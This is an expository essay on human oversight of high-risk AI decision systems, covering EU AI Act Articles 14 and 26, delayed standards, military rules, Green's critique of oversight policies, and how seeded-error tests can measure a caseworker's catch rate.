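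## What the law asks of operators, and how to test it

Suppose the caseworker who checks an AI system's decisions on housing benefit works in the European Union. The EU's AI Act treats such systems as "high-risk", along with many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Two of its articles will shape her job, though neither places a duty on her. Article 14 covers what the system must allow her to do, and mainly binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the housing office.

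### Five abilities

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Operators must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. For the caseworker, one relevant limitation is that the system sometimes counts student loans as income. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing that the system is 95% accurate overall.

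They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Skitka's students missed as many unannounced events after learning about automation errors as before. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that nobody has a clear standard for when an overseer recognises automation bias. The requirement is also one-sided, since Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

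The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.7" beside a claim, the caseworker has to know whether this means a 70% chance of fraud or a score higher than those of 70% of other claims.

The fourth is to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. A provider can build a button for this but can't stop a manager from resenting operators' use of it.

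Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Article 14 sets no time limit, so a button that takes ten seconds to stop the system might seem to comply even if the system can cause harm in nine. What counts as a safe state also depends on the job. If the housing system halts the day before rents are due, tenants may go unpaid, so somebody has to decide beforehand who will process the claims by hand.

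These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Understanding and interpretation give the operator epistemic access, overriding and stopping give causal power, and awareness of bias is somewhat relevant to self-control. None of the five abilities has to do with whether the operator wants to reduce the risk.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their freedom.

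### Who owes what

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the deployer's duties. Set beside Article 14, they divide the work roughly as follows.

| | The provider | The housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Makes the system's limits understandable | Assigns people with the necessary competence and training |
| Overriding | Builds in a way to reject an output | Gives those people the authority to use it |
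| Working conditions | Identifies oversight measures for the office to carry out | Gives "the necessary support" |
| Danger | Builds in a way to stop safely | Monitors the system, suspends its use if it may present a serious risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |
| Records | Builds a system that logs events | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

The word "support" probably has to cover most of what decides whether the caseworker can do her job, including her workload, her breaks and how her manager treats reversals. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It sets no maximum number of cases per day, so an office that gives her eight minutes per case could argue that it complies. A court might disagree if eight minutes were plainly too short to check anything, because she would then have authority but no time to use it.

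The division also lets each side blame the other. If the caseworker never learns about the student loans, the provider can point to page 60 of the instructions, and the office can say the instructions were unclear. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of the programmers and commanders, where the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the person who needs it.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

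These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the five abilities unchanged. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits, hiring and policing, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

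Older systems get more time to comply. If the housing office's system is on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the provider and the office have until August 2030, because a public authority uses it. A bank with an equally old credit-scoring system has no deadline unless the design changes significantly. The provider can even keep selling new copies of the same model.

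The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that already applies. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to "take measures to support" its development, and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter duty to assign competent and trained people to high-risk systems, but it will only apply from the later dates.

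One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems was out, on quality management.

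The German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft standard for human oversight on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to a housing office that only wants to know how to staff its oversight. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have announced a temporary fast track for AI standards, which skips the final vote if the public consultation goes well and leaves any comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes that route, its first version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

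The European Commission still has to publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. In May 2026 it published only a draft on which systems count as high-risk, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The draft had been due in February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It isn't binding, but it clarifies that human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. The housing office therefore can't avoid the rules by having a caseworker sign every decision.

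### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The best-known military rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but needn't control it manually.

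The directive is therefore closer to Roorda's position than to Asaro's. The person who sent the drone swarm to the area near Bakhmut might satisfy it by choosing the area with care, even if nobody could call the drones back. The EU's rule for civilian systems is stricter in requiring a way to intervene while the system is in use. The directive demands more beforehand, including realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

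States have discussed a common rule in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A 2025 draft from their group of experts refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one that most campaigners for a treaty prefer. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and it had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. Its mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if all states accepted the phrase, they would still have to decide whether a commander who chose the area an hour earlier has exercised control.

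### Green's argument

All these rules assume that people can do what the rules require. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues in four steps that people mostly can't, and that requiring oversight anyway does harm.

Governments rely on people to correct algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require officials to keep their discretion. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but they broadly mean that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers other information too.

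People usually fail at overseeing automated decisions. An organization can easily satisfy a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. The elements of "meaningful" oversight don't solve the problem either, since explanations can make people trust wrong answers and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

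Third, the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it because judges could decide how much weight to give it. It then upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this is contradictory, since there is no reason to show judges the score unless it may change a sentence, in which case its flaws matter.

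Finally, oversight moves blame from the people who chose the system to the people who use it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked more carefully, but somebody more senior had decided to give them a tool with that error rate.

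Green concludes that human oversight, as these policies use it, creates a false sense of security. The second and fourth steps of Green's argument fit much of the evidence on automation bias and on operators who take the blame for failures they could hardly prevent. The third has less support. The Wisconsin case shows that judges can reason this way, but Green doesn't measure how many agencies would have rejected a flawed algorithm if they couldn't have promised oversight. Some might have bought it anyway and used it with no human check.

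The second step also needs a qualification, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people did better on average with AI than alone. An algorithm can therefore improve people's decisions even when they are poor at correcting it. That doesn't help a defendant imprisoned because of a faulty score, but it means a government can't assume that going back to unaided officials will reduce mistakes.

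### Proof before use

Green proposes **institutional oversight** rather than removing the human and letting the algorithm decide alone. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
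|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test whether they can. It would start with experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, then test the staff who would use the system. It would publish the results and need approval for the plan from the public or an elected body, just as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

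Before letting the system refuse any claims, the housing office would therefore have to show that caseworkers notice wrongly counted student loans. If it couldn't, it shouldn't use the system to refuse claims. If it went ahead without evidence and a caseworker missed an error, Green would put most of the responsibility on the managers.

The AI Act goes only part of the way towards this. Public bodies must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how the body will carry out human oversight, but describing oversight is much easier than producing evidence that it works.

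Green's proposal has drawbacks. Experiments take time and expertise, and a small town may have neither. An elected council may also approve a bad system because it saves money. If unaided caseworkers make many mistakes, claimants continue to suffer from them while the system is tested. A fair test would therefore compare the system with what the office does now, as well as with perfection.

### Do people catch errors after all?

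Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and designs that helped people do so. Green mentions one such case, the child-welfare hotline where staff overrode many wrong scores. People are more likely to succeed when they have information that the system lacks, know the task better than it does, or can check an answer much faster than they could work it out.

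Oversight could work, because these conditions are specific enough to design for. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight and calls the upper limit an open question. The remaining disagreement is about who should have to show that the conditions hold in a particular office. Green seems right that the housing office should, because it can run a test that a tenant who has lost her benefit can't.

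Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Sterz and colleagues list several, including attention to ethical considerations and unusual cases, accountability, and human autonomy. A tenant may reasonably want a person to hear why she missed a deadline, even if that person predicts fraud no better than the system. This is a good reason to keep a human involved, but the oversight in Article 14 has a different aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the office wants tenants to get a hearing, it should check how many got one and whether the hearing could change the result. Green also warns that even perfect oversight can't make an unjust use of AI just, since correcting every false match in a mass surveillance system, for example, makes the surveillance work better.

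Green's evidence is also narrower than the title suggests, because the paper defines human oversight as judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. A developer who notices that refusals of students have doubled can find the error without spotting it in any single case. Systemic oversight doesn't fix a law that relies on the caseworker, but it gives the office another way to find errors she misses.

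### Checklists and performance tests

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to check whether an office meets Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the office has told the operator about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether operators who monitor the system for a set time detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

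Checklists are cheap and familiar, but they measure what an office has provided, and people can have all of it and still fail. Uber's test operation in Tempe would have done well on one because it had weeks of training, working controls and a ban on phones. A checklist could have included whether anyone regularly looked at the footage of the drivers, but only if somebody had thought of that item before the crash. Langer and colleagues note that the list of possible requirements is endless.

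Performance tests measure the right thing but cost much more. They require people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one office may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Some aims also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so testers have to choose one before they can test whether a caseworker detects unfairness.

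Langer and colleagues worry that without a testable standard, small companies may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while others can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. However, an office with excellent paperwork and inattentive staff would clearly pass the checklist and so never be tested. It would be better to choose the method according to the possible harm, and to require a performance test wherever a missed error could lead to someone losing their home, their freedom or their life.

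### Twenty-nine seeded errors

The simplest performance test uses **seeded errors**, which are planted on purpose and can also help keep operators alert. Suppose the office wants to know whether the caseworker notices refusals in which the system has counted a student loan as income. It can invent some refusals with this error and mix them in with her real cases.

If she catches a share *c* of such errors, and each one is a separate trial, the probability that she catches all of *n* seeded errors is

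*c*ⁿ.

An operator who catches exactly 90% of errors would catch 28 out of 28 with a probability of 0.9²⁸ = 5.2%, and 29 out of 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. Anyone with a lower catch rate would be less likely to catch them all. So if she catches all 29, the office can say with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of errors of this kind.

The same calculation gives the numbers for other standards.

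| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Errors needed if she misses none | Errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testing against even the lowest standard would be informative. An office that planted five obvious errors and saw its caseworker approve three would learn within a week that its human review was unreliable.

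Good operators often fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a failure doesn't show that she is below the standard. If the office uses 61 errors and allows two misses, it gets the same confidence and her chance of passing rises to 41%. Retakes make the test easier to pass. An operator who catches exactly 90% of errors has about a 38% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts, so the best attempt alone is weak evidence that an operator meets the standard.

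She could also pass by rejecting everything, so the office has to count the correct decisions she overturns as well. By the same arithmetic, if she overturns none of 29 correct decisions, the office can be 95% confident that she accepts at least 90% of correct decisions.

Each result covers one kind of error, so testing for ten kinds would require 290 seeded errors. Passing the test on student loans does not show whether she would notice that the system had confused a tenant's records with a neighbour's.

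### How a good score can mislead

An operator who knows she is being tested may check more carefully than usual. This problem is worst with a single test before an inspection. The office can reduce it by spreading the seeded errors over several months without saying when they will appear. It should still tell staff that it seeds errors, since they may otherwise feel tricked when they find out. If the seeding never stops, the problem largely disappears, because the way staff behave under test becomes the way they ordinarily behave.

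Seeded errors are also usually more common than real ones, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. A test that mixed 29 errors with 29 correct decisions could make the caseworker look like a decent safeguard even if she missed most real errors in her daily work.

Making seeded errors rarer makes the test more realistic but slower. If the caseworker handles 60 cases a day and one in 100 contains a seeded error, she needs about 48 working days to see 29 errors. At one in 1,000, she would need more than 480 days, and the provider would probably have replaced the system by then. An office can compromise by seeding errors in about one case in 100 and treating the result as an upper estimate if real errors are much rarer.

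The most serious limitation is that a test can be seeded only with kinds of error that someone has thought of. Using past complaints and errors from other offices will widen the selection, and so will having someone other than the trainer write the cases. Even so, an operator who passes has only shown that she catches the kinds of error her employer anticipated.

To look for the others, the office can have an experienced colleague redo a random sample of her approved decisions from the original documents, without seeing what the system or the caseworker decided. If the colleague checks 299 and finds no mistakes, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved decisions contain a mistake the colleague would have recognised. This check can find mistakes that nobody predicted the system would make, but it is expensive and won't reveal a misunderstanding that the whole office shares.
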